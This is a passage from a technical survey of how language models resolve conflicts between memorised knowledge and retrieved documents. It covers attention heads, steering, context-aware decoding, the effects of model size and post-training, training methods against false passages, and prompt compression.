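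*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, suggests that head removal is weaker on realistic passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, tested on Natural Questions passages with swapped names, head removal raised memorised answers from 33.7% to 48.3%, but answers from the passage only from 49.4% to 52.4%.

*ReDeEP* (2024) used the same division of roles to explain why RAG answers contain statements that the retrieved documents do not support. It attributed these statements to feed-forward layers adding too much memorised information and copying heads failing to carry over what the documents say. The method detects unsupported statements by measuring both effects, and a companion method makes them less frequent by weakening those feed-forward layers and strengthening the copying heads.

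These studies assume that a head keeps the same role from one prompt to the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenged that assumption in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary, the paper found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. A head that promotes the answer from memory in a one-sentence test might promote the document's answer in a longer passage, and removing it would have the opposite of the intended effect. The transfer from capitals to languages shows that roles can be stable across similar short prompts, but a new document format is a much harder test.

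One response is to adjust components separately for each prompt. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) attach a small gate to every feed-forward layer. Each gate reads the residual stream and multiplies the layer's output by a number between 0 and 2, so it can weaken or strengthen recall. They trained only the gates, rewarding answers that matched the reference and had the right format. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with the supplied documents on six question sets. Its average score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 56.0 to 67.0.

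Better formatting explains part of this gain. On three of those sets, the model averaged 59.9 without gates, 65.2 with gates trained only for format, and 69.1 with the full reward. The larger Qwen3-8B improved only from 75.1 to 75.9 across the six sets, perhaps because it already used the documents well.

### The layers where the answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to track the conflict across the layers of 31 models, on prompts like those of Yu and colleagues. At each layer, they subtracted the log-probability of the memorised capital from that of the capital in the prompt, so a positive difference means that the prompt's answer is more probable at that layer. In every family of models, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

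This fits the sequence that Jin and colleagues found, in which early layers gather information about the words and later ones bring an answer to the final position. The early layers may still play a part in the choice, though. The logit lens reads each layer as if it were the last, so it could miss an early preference encoded in another form.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, used a different method and also found the clearest signal in later layers. They trained a simple classifier on the residual stream of Llama 3 models to tell whether an answer came from memory or the prompt. It worked well on tasks like those it was trained on. But when they trained it on factual questions and tested it on programming tasks, where the prompt might declare a familiar function obsolete, accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers, no better than guessing. The best result was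 80.65%, in a few layers of the largest model. The signal of a conflict therefore seems to depend partly on the subject, which makes it harder to build a general conflict detector.

### One direction for many conflicts

Lou and colleagues found a control that transfers better than a single head. They collected questions that a model answered correctly from memory but answered wrongly when given a false passage. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the last token with and without the passage, and chose a layer where the two sets of recordings differed most in direction. The average recording without the passage minus the average with it gives a steering direction:

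steering direction = average state without passage − average state with passage

Adding a multiple of this direction while the model reads a new passage makes it more likely to answer from memory, and subtracting it makes it more likely to answer from the passage. On Natural Questions with swapped names, adding the direction raised the share of memorised answers from 32.8% to 80.9% for Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting it raised the share of passage-based answers from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma and from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama.

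The researchers then applied the direction learned from these questions to other sets without refitting it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. In MemoTrap, the model is told to give familiar sayings unusual endings, so "context" there means the ending it was told to give.

| Test set | Memorised answers, before and after steering to memory | Context answers, before and after steering to context |
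|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

Steering worked in both directions on all four sets, but it barely changed the answers on CounterFact, where the head that Yu and colleagues found had also failed. Steering towards context raised Llama's score from 62.0% to 82.0% on RGB, a retrieval test in which the model succeeds by accepting deliberately false documents. The score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8% on CRAG, where the retrieved passages may be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

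It is less certain what the direction represents. Lou and colleagues argue that it reflects a choice between sources, since directions built from agreeing or irrelevant passages had weaker effects. But the difference was often moderate. On ParaConflict, the figure for memorised answers in this comparison rose from 15.9% without steering to 86.5% with the direction from conflicting passages and 74.0% with the one from irrelevant passages. Much of the effect may therefore come from a general signal that the prompt contains any passage.

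This could also explain how a direction can transfer even when individual heads change roles. Steering acts on the sum of what all the components have added, so it may not matter which heads produced that sum for a particular prompt.

Steering also harms some answers when there is no conflict. On questions that Llama answered correctly without steering or a conflicting passage, steering towards memory lowered accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the question set. Steering towards context lowered it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. Like further training, steering requires access to the model's internals.

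### Context-aware decoding

Under the odds account, if the document's contribution is too small to outweigh memory, a program can enlarge it before the model picks a token, without changing the inside of the network. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding. In one of their examples, LLaMA received a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, it answered "Two".

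The program runs the model with and without the document at each step and combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with document − *a* × score without document

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and *a* = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The table gives an example with invented scores and *a* = 0.5, where the question is who the world champions are.

| Answer | Score without document | Score with document | Adjusted score |
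|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

Without the document, Argentina leads by 2.5 points. Adding the document shifts the scores by 2 points in Spain's favour, so Argentina still leads by 0.5. The correction makes the shift 1.5 times as large, or 3 points, which puts Spain ahead by 0.5. Memory still counts in full, because the formula subtracts the score without the document only to isolate the document's contribution, which it then multiplies by 1 + *a*.

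Shi and colleagues used *a* = 1 for conflicts. On Natural Questions with swapped names, the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that exactly matched the altered document rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the unaltered questions, its correct answers rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, had much less room to improve, and its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% with altered documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% with unaltered ones.

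Context-aware decoding also helped with summaries. When summarizing an obituary of an Irish actor, one model added that he had died aged 82, which the article didn't mention. With the method, the model kept to the article.

### The cost on ordinary questions

Later tests found a much larger loss of accuracy when memory and document agree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, applied context-aware decoding with *a* = 1 to Llama3-8B. Accuracy on TriviaQA with ordinary documents fell from 88.6% to 55.8%.

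The formula suggests one reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the right answer a probability of 98% without the document and 99% with it, while the probability of some other word in the document rises from 0.0001% to 0.2%. With *a* = 1, the method ranks candidates by the square of the probability with the document divided by the probability without it. The right answer gets 0.99² ÷ 0.98, or about 1, and the other word gets 0.002² ÷ 0.000001, or 4. The other word ranks higher because the document made it 2,000 times more likely, even though it was still very unlikely. An answer the model already knew can't rise by nearly as large a factor, because its probability is already close to 100%.

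Researchers have therefore tried to limit the correction to cases of conflict. AdaCAD compares the probabilities with and without the document at each token and corrects more strongly when they are further apart. COIECD uses unusual changes in uncertainty to identify tokens that involve a conflict. Zhou, Li and colleagues propose DCRD, which first uses a trained classifier to predict from the model's attention weights whether the question involves a conflict. These weights show how much each head draws on the document and how much on the answer so far. If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model answers normally. Otherwise, DCRD applies a version of context-aware decoding whose strength depends on the same weights.

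| Method, with Llama3-8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Natural Questions with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 88.6% | 67.4% | 47.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 55.8% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| COIECD | 87.5% | 68.4% | 52.1% |
| AdaCAD | 86.3% | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| DCRD | 88.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |

The last column counts answers that follow the altered document. All three variants avoid most of the damage on ordinary questions, and DCRD does best overall. But its classifier must be trained on examples of conflicts. With Llama2-7B, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points when the researchers trained the classifier on one question set and tested it on another. The drop might be larger with a new kind of document, because the classifiers of Bae and colleagues transferred poorly from questions to code.

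### CK-PLUG

*Parameters vs. Context* presents CK-PLUG, a method that can shift answers towards either the model's memory or the supplied document. It detects conflict between the two by measuring entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities. For probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero when the model is certain. Bi and colleagues found that supporting documents sharply lowered entropy at the tokens that carry the answer, while conflicting documents tended to raise it. CK-PLUG therefore intervenes only at tokens where the document makes the model less certain.

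In the earlier World Cup example, the odds of 50 to 1 from memory give an entropy of 0.14 bits. With the report, the odds are 4 to 1 and the entropy rises to 0.72 bits, so CK-PLUG would detect a conflict. It would miss a conflict in which the document far outweighs memory. If the report favoured Spain by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 200 to 1 and the entropy only 0.05 bits, lower than without the document.

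When CK-PLUG detects a conflict, it weights the two contributions from the odds account and considers only the leading candidates from each source:

new score = α × memory's contribution + (1 − α) × document's contribution

With α = 0, only the report counts and Spain leads by 200 to 1. With α = 1, only memory counts and Argentina leads by 50 to 1. With α = 0.5, both contributions shrink by half, so the order of the answers stays the same.

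Bi and colleagues tested these settings on Natural Questions with altered documents. The memorisation ratio of Llama3-8B was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% with α = 0 and 71.9% with α = 1. Some answers still came from memory at α = 0 and from the documents at α = 1, perhaps partly because CK-PLUG does not adjust tokens when it detects no conflict.

A developer seldom knows in advance which source deserves more weight, so CK-PLUG also has an automatic setting:

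α = entropy with document ÷ (entropy without document + entropy with document)

The automatic setting is meant to favour the more certain source, but it can only shift answers towards memory, because CK-PLUG intervenes only when entropy is higher with the document, and α is then always above 0.5. In the World Cup example, α would be 0.84, and the model, which had favoured Spain by 4 to 1, would favour Argentina by about 11 to 1. The formula gives the report less weight because of the uncertainty, although the uncertainty comes from the report's clash with an outdated memory.

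On ordinary retrieval tasks, the automatic setting mostly brought small gains. Llama3-8B's score rose from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. When Li, Huang and colleagues tested CK-PLUG for comparison in *SPARK*, it raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 63.1 but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 75.1 to 69.5.

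### When the document is false

None of these decoding methods checks whether the document is true. Suppose a model trained after the 2026 final correctly favours Spain over Portugal by 50 to 1 from memory, and a forged report of a Portuguese win shifts the odds towards Portugal by a factor of 20. Without context-aware decoding, the model still gives the right answer, with odds of 2.5 to 1. Context-aware decoding with *a* = 0.5 raises that factor from 20 to 20^1.5, or about 89, so Portugal leads by 1.8 to 1. The tests with swapped names would count this false answer as a success.

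Detecting a conflict isn't enough to tell whether the document or memory is right, because a forged report and a genuine correction can disagree with memory in the same way. DCRD gives the document more weight whenever it predicts a conflict, which would help someone plant a false report. The automatic setting of CK-PLUG gives memory more weight whenever it detects a conflict, which would make the model more likely to keep naming Argentina as champions after Spain had won.

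## Comparisons across model size and training

Steering and changes to decoding adjust a model after it has been trained. How much adjustment the model needs depends partly on its size, measured in parameters, and on its training. Researchers have compared models on both, and the results for size at first seem contradictory.

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models that anyone can download, ranging from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion. They also tested Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and Ministral-3 models from Mistral. As in Yu and colleagues' experiment, each prompt stated a falsehood and then asked about it: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The prompts also covered official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and companies' founders and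 headquarters.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Spearman's correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was +0.53, pooled over the six kinds of fact. This measure compares the models' rankings on the two quantities, and is +1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The trend was uneven. It was strongest among the Qwen3 base models, the versions Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, yet the 2.8-billion-parameter version gave the memorised capital about 64% of the time, the 6.9-billion version 34%, and the 12-billion version 44%.

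A model can override a document from memory only if it remembers an answer, so the researchers also asked for each fact without the false sentence. Accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters did not name the right author for any book. The smaller models gave almost no memorised answers to the conflict questions about authors, mainly because they did not know the answers rather than out of faithfulness to the context.

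The results for each kind of fact suggest how much this matters.

| Kind of fact | Memorised answers, average of all models | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | +0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | +0.48 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book author | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company founder | 7% | +0.81 |

Every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters, including fairly small ones, recalled 85% or more of the facts about languages and capitals. The link between size and memorised answers is weakest for these facts, so much of the pooled correlation probably comes from larger models recalling more facts. That may not explain all of it, since the link is still positive for capitals.

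Another test shows that small models can follow the context without understanding it. The researchers changed the false sentence to a true one, "The capital of Poland is not London." Pythia-160M still preferred the named city in 97% of prompts, about as often as when the sentence said that London was the capital. For Pythia-12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model seems to copy whichever city the prompt names, which would count as faithfulness in a conflict experiment.

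### Why larger models can be both more and less stubborn

In the study that introduced the "Bob said" prompt, Zhou and colleagues also compared four sizes of OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 0.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, on Natural Questions with swapped names. Among the questions that each model could answer from memory, the memorisation ratio generally fell with size, so the larger models abandoned their remembered answers more readily. But on the full set of questions, the ratio rose with size, consistent with the later result of Fouilhé and colleagues.

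An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two models face 100 questions, each with a document that contradicts the true answer.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it knows | 20 | 80 |
| Memorised answers it keeps despite the document | 10 | 24 |
| Share kept, among facts it knows | 50% | 30% |
| Share kept, among all 100 questions | 10% | 24% |

The large model is less likely to choose any one memorized answer over the documents, but it has four times as many memorized answers, so it overrides the documents more than twice as often in total. In the real experiment, the smallest model could answer 121 of the questions from memory and the largest could answer 2,773.

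The comparison among known facts is also flawed, because each model is tested on different questions. The few facts that a small model can recall are likely to be famous, and models are often less likely to abandon their remembered answers about famous facts. Suppose that the large model in the example keeps its remembered answer for 12 of the 20 facts that both models can recall, and for 12 of the 60 that only it can recall. It then keeps 60% of the shared facts, compared with the small model's 50%. Its lower overall rate comes entirely from the extra, more obscure facts. A fairer test would use only the facts that all the models can recall. Without such a test, the falling ratio does not establish that a larger model is more likely to abandon the same memory.

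Both experiments used false documents. Kortukov and colleagues instead tested the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 on real documents that corrected a model's mistakes. The small model kept its old answer in 1.6% of cases on average and the large one in 2%, so size made little difference. Inserting the wrong answer after the passage raised the rate by 7.9 percentage points for the small model and 4.8 for the large one. The researchers suggest that using a larger model may be a workable, though costly, way to reduce this error.

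One pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. When the wrong answer appeared naturally in the passage, the override rate rose by similar amounts for both models. The models also answered different questions, because each was tested only on those it had got wrong from memory. The researchers rounded the large model's parameters to 4 bits to save computing power, but not the small model's. The larger model was also worse at using the document on TriviaQA, where it took the right answer from the text 65.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the smaller one.

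### Common and rare subjects

Yu and colleagues had found that models give the memorised capital more often for countries that are common in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on all 31 models. Most developers do not publish their training text, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. They divided the prompts into ten equal groups, from the rarest countries to the most common.

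In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer became clearly more likely as the country became more common. The effect was very large in Pythia-12B, which gave the memorised capital 10.9% of the time for the rarest group of countries and 74.5% for the most common.

The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-14B result may mean little, because the model gave the memorised answer less than 3% of the time in every group, which left almost no room for a difference. Qwen3-32B and the base version of Qwen3-14B are better counterexamples. Qwen3-32B gave the memorised answer 11.4% of the time for the rarest countries and 9.3% for the most common, and the base version of Qwen3-14B gave it 25.3% and 24.0% of the time.

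Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia was trained on, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for the model to learn them well. Alternatively, the estimated frequencies may not match how often the countries appear in Qwen3's training text. Even if the first explanation is right, frequency could still matter for large models, because capitals are easy facts and Llama 4 Maverick resisted false statements more on popular subjects than on obscure ones in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

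### Longer passages and different questions

A single false sentence does not closely resemble a retrieved document, so Fouilhé and colleagues also tested passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. All 31 models followed the context more often with these passages. The share of answers that followed it rose by a median of 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 39% to 97%.

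The passages also removed most of the difference between large and small models. When given passages, 27 of the 31 models followed the context at least 90% of the time. The exceptions were the smallest Pythia model and the three Ministral-3 Instruct models. The finding that larger models rely more on memory therefore applies mainly to bare statements, and it may be of little relevance to a system that supplies whole paragraphs.

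Xie and colleagues had earlier attributed a similar gain to the coherence of the passage. For Pythia, length alone may be enough. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that followed the context rose from 29% to 93%. But the same text lowered the share by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and 39 points for the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Only the coherent passages raised the share in every model family.

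The wording of the question had the largest effect. After the false sentence, the researchers either asked a question or gave the model the start of a sentence to complete. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when prompted with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and its equivalents for other countries, but it did so 95.0% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Testing only one wording would have given a clear but misleading result. The question form may resemble a reading exercise, while "of course" suggests common knowledge.

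Larger Pythia models were also more sensitive to wording. The gap between the wordings grew from 22.6 points in the smallest model to 89.8 in the largest, probably because smaller models have less in memory to switch to. Ranking models by how much they rely on memory is therefore risky, because another wording could change the order.

### What post-training changes

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text produces the base model and supplies most of its knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or, for reasoning models, to work through a problem before answering.

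Fouilhé and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base versions and found that post-training had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. It lowered the share by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version. Both Ministral-3 versions were compared with the same base models, so the gap of about 26 points between them comes from post-training. Some changes were larger than these averages. On questions about authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3-8B.

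These tests gave every model plain text, without the special formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and let it write only ten tokens. The developers did not intend their models to be used this way. Ten tokens left a reasoning model no room to reason, so the figure of −5.0 is weak evidence of how it would handle a conflict in normal use.

The method also requires the probabilities of particular answers, so the researchers could use it only on models with public parameters, the largest of which had 32 billion. Experiments on commercial models, such as Jeripity Venkata's on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, show how finished products behave. But those products differ in size, training text and post-training, so the results cannot show which of these causes any difference in their behavior.

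### How reliance on context rises and then falls

Comparing the base and finished models also misses what happens in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied models during instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. They trained Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public collections of examples and tested them every 50 training steps. One test passage says the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote the *Iliad*, and a model that names Kepler as the author is relying on the context.

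At first, instruction tuning made the models more faithful to the context, as expected. For Llama2-7B, the share of answers that followed the false passages rose from about 30% to 60% across the tests, then dropped to around 35% as training continued. The other models and collections showed the same rise and fall, which Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion. Telling Llama2-7B to answer only from the context did not prevent the inversion.

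Meanwhile, the models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would continue training well past the point where the model was most faithful to documents.

A rise of 30 points followed by a fall of 25 would appear as a gain of 5 in a comparison of the base and finished models. Such offsetting changes may help explain why Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect of post-training. But they can't fully explain the results for the Ministral-3 Instruct models, because those models ended up much less faithful to the context than their base versions.

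Goyal and colleagues base their explanation on a difference between training examples. One example might pair the statement that Emmy loved playing the violin with a question about which instrument she played. The model has no prior information about Emmy, so it has to use the passage. If the example were about Einstein instead, the model could answer from either the passage or memory, because it already associates him with the violin. Goyal and colleagues call examples like the one about Emmy "context-critical".

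The examples a model does worst on influence its training most. With the usual training objective, the push on the right answer's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "violin" starts at 5% for Emmy and 60% for Einstein. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.40, so the Emmy example dominates, and the model learns to use the passage. Later, the probabilities might be 97% and 85%, which makes the pushes 0.03 and 0.15, so the Einstein example dominates. Relying more on memory raises the probability of "violin" for Einstein, so the model starts to use the passage less.

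They proved that this happens in a much simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head. In that model, the score of each answer is a weighted sum:

score = attention to context × support from context + attention to subject × support from subject + a similar term for the relation

In the question about Thailand's capital, "Thailand" is the subject and "capital" is the relation. The support from the subject represents what the model remembers about Thailand. Under the assumptions of the proof, the first training step shifts attention towards the context and the second shifts it back towards the subject. Adding examples that ask for a fact without supplying any context strengthens the shift towards the subject.

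The proof covers only two steps in a tiny model, so the experiments on real models matter more. Goyal and colleagues first tested a simpler explanation, that the models were memorising more facts during the tuning. They removed all examples about countries and capitals from Alpaca, one of the collections, but Llama2-7B's reliance on context still rose and fell when they tested it on capitals.

Next they kept only the Alpaca examples that came with a context, about 30% of the total, and reliance on context still fell. So a lack of practice with documents was not the whole cause either. Finally, they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context, such as the one about Einstein, and reliance on context barely fell. The same filter prevented the fall when they trained the model on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

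This last result is the best evidence for the explanation, because removing the suspected cause removed the effect. The researchers also found that average attention to the context rose and fell during training, but they caution that attention in a deep network is hard to interpret. All these experiments used 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters, and post-training has since become more elaborate.

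In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using information in the user's message when the prompt had the usual chat formatting. They also found that few training examples in three collections depended on text supplied by the user, and they suspect that models learn from this to give the user's text less weight. If so, the tests of Fouilhé and colleagues, which left out the chat formatting, could make instruction-tuned models look more faithful to the context than they are in a chat.

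### Training models to follow the context

The filter that prevented the fall is not always practical, because many collections do not separate the context from the request. It also lowered scores on standard tests in these experiments. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies.

One remedy was to add passages with swapped names to the training material and reward the model for giving the swapped name. Memory leads to the wrong answer in these passages, so they should counteract examples like the one about Einstein. When the added passages amounted to 10% of Alpaca, the model became much more faithful to false biographies, which resembled the added material. It did not improve at giving famous sayings an unusual ending on request. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. Longpre and colleagues had reported much better results from the same remedy,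 but with a model trained only to answer questions from passages.

The other remedy was to train only the parts of the network that control where attention goes, leaving the stored facts unchanged. This helped with false passages about world facts but not with biographies or sayings.

Wang and colleagues scored how strongly each training response depended on the user's text, and added a marker to the requests whose responses scored high. A developer can then include the marker to signal that the answer should come from the supplied text. Models trained this way did better on tasks that depend on the context.

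More specialised training can work better but may damage other abilities. Kortukov and colleagues trained Llama2-7B further on each of their question sets. On average, this lowered the rate at which the model repeated its old wrong answer from 1.6% to 1.2%. Planting that answer after the passage raised the rate by 4.3 points, compared with 7.9 before the training. They warn that such a model may become less useful for other tasks. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) measured such a loss. Training Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to the context, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Its answers also became shorter, but the scores fell even among answers of similar length.

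*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also trains models to trust what they retrieve, using passages from the ConFiQA question set that contradict the models' memory. Other researchers have used ConFiQA to train models to do the opposite.

### Training models to resist false documents

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the true answer even when the passage supports a false one. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely.

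The model writes some answers with the retrieved passages and some without them. An answer earns a reward if it matches the reference answer. The method then pools the two groups and calculates how much better or worse than average each answer is:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers with a false passage in the prompt and four without it. All four written with the passage are wrong, and three of the four written without it are right. The average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.3. Training then makes these right answers more likely *when the false passage is in the prompt*, although the model wrote them without it.

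Retrieved passages are usually helpful, so ordinary training would mostly discourage answers from memory. Knowledgeable-R1 prevents this by shrinking the penalty when an answer from memory is worse than average. In training on ConFiQA, the penalty fell to 1% of its normal size within eight steps.

A later method, TRACE, trains a model on debates between models. It is described in *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with the CK-PLUG paper but comes from a different team. The model being trained proposes an answer, a stronger model criticises it, and a third determines when to end the debate, which lasts at most five rounds. Training makes the right answers from these debates more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It also discourages the model from cutting answers short, such as answering "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States".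 The trained model answers without a debate.

The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on ConFiQA for Qwen2.5-7B. An answer counts as correct only if it is true, even when the passage says otherwise. The multi-step questions require combining several facts, and one of those facts is wrong in their false passages.

| Method | Multi-step, true passages | Multi-step, false passages | Single-step, true passages | Single-step, false passages |
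|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, no training | 27.7% | 25.9% | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Passages, no training | 65.7% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% | 80.9% | 29.4% |
| TRACE | 90.9% | 47.6% | 86.9% | 37.5% |

Both methods make the model much better at resisting false passages without making it ignore true ones. Lin and colleagues report a 22.89-point advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when the passages are false, but this covers only questions the model could already answer from memory. Over all single-step questions, the advantage was about 3 points, and the model still did slightly worse with false passages than it had with no passages before training.

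On multi-step questions with false passages, both methods scored far above 25.9%, the share that the untrained model answered correctly without passages. The methods must therefore do more than protect what the model already knew. The passages still contain some true facts that help, and training on similar questions may also have improved the model's recall or the form of its answers.

For retrieval, the greatest danger of such training is that a model will reject a document that rightly corrects it. Lin and colleagues report results for cases where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. On one set of multi-step questions, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 69.1% of these correctly, compared with 72.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On single-step questions it did slightly better, at 73.1% against 72.0%. Any loss of accuracy was therefore small in this test. But the model had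 trained on the same kinds of true and altered passages, in equal numbers, and may have learned to recognise how the altered ones were made, a clue it would not have when judging a true report that Spain had beaten Argentina.

There are also reasons for some caution about TRACE's lead over Knowledgeable-R1. Huang and colleagues report scores for the earlier methods that are identical to those in Lin and colleagues' paper, and appear to have copied them instead of running every method under the same conditions. Part of the lead also comes from more complete answers rather than a better choice between memory and context. When Huang and colleagues removed the training against stopping early, the average score fell from 65.5% to 61.4%, a larger drop than when they removed the debates.

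TRACE was also weaker when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, a mix closer to what a search engine returns. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.2% with TRACE and 37.1% with Knowledgeable-R1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the right paragraphs and combining their facts, skills that debates about conflicting answers do not teach.

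## Experiments comparing answers from full and condensed documents

Condensing documents can improve or worsen a model's answers. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, tested Mistral-7B on HotpotQA's multi-step questions. The model answered 66.4% of the questions correctly with all the supplied paragraphs and 77.2% with only the relevant ones. A perfect condenser, which removed only the distracting paragraphs, would therefore have added almost 11 points. The two real condensers they tested lowered the score to about 30%.

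Condensing also lets a system supply more documents. A prompt with room for ten full passages might hold condensed versions of fifty, and fifty passages are more likely to contain the answer.

### Why less information can produce better answers

In information theory, mutual information (*I*) measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *A* be the answer to a question, *D* the documents and *S* a summary that a condenser makes from those documents alone. According to the data-processing inequality:

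*I*(*A*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *D*)

A condensed text made only from its source cannot hold more information about the answer than the source does. If a reader can't tell from the documents who won a match, they can't tell from such a summary either. But a condenser that is a language model also has its own memory, so it can add facts that the documents lack or replace facts that they contain. *When Less is More* (2026) found that larger condensers do not reliably avoid this.

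The inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn, but real readers miss much of the text they are given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader finds the key sentence 70% of the time in ten full passages and 95% of the time in a short summary that contains it. If the condenser keeps that sentence for 90% of questions, the reader finds it 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95), which is better than with the full passages. If the condenser keeps it for only 60%, the figure falls to 57%, which is worse. A reader that already finds the sentence 95% of the time in the full passages would lose 9.5 points even with the better condenser.

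Xu and colleagues found that condensing retrieved documents helped GPT-2 predict Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. It was 37.8 without documents, 35.5 with five documents and 32.9 with only the top-ranked one. It fell to 30.4 with the single most helpful sentence from the five documents, even though that sentence contained no information the documents lacked. The researchers chose the sentence by looking at the correct continuation, which a condenser can't do in practice. Their trained extractive condenser reached 33.7.

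### Weaker evidence against the same memory

In the earlier World Cup example, a vague report favoured Spain by only 20 to 1, which left the answer from memory ahead by 2.5 to 1. A condenser could produce such a report by dropping the date and the source, leaving "Spain beat Argentina in the final." This summary no longer shows whether the match took place after the model's training ended, or whether a news agency or an anonymous user described it, so the model answers from memory even though the summary is correct.

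The outcome depends on how strong the memory is. If memory favoured Argentina by only 5 to 1, the same summary would still leave the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of Spain. Condensing should therefore cause the most overrides on well-known subjects, where memories are strongest.

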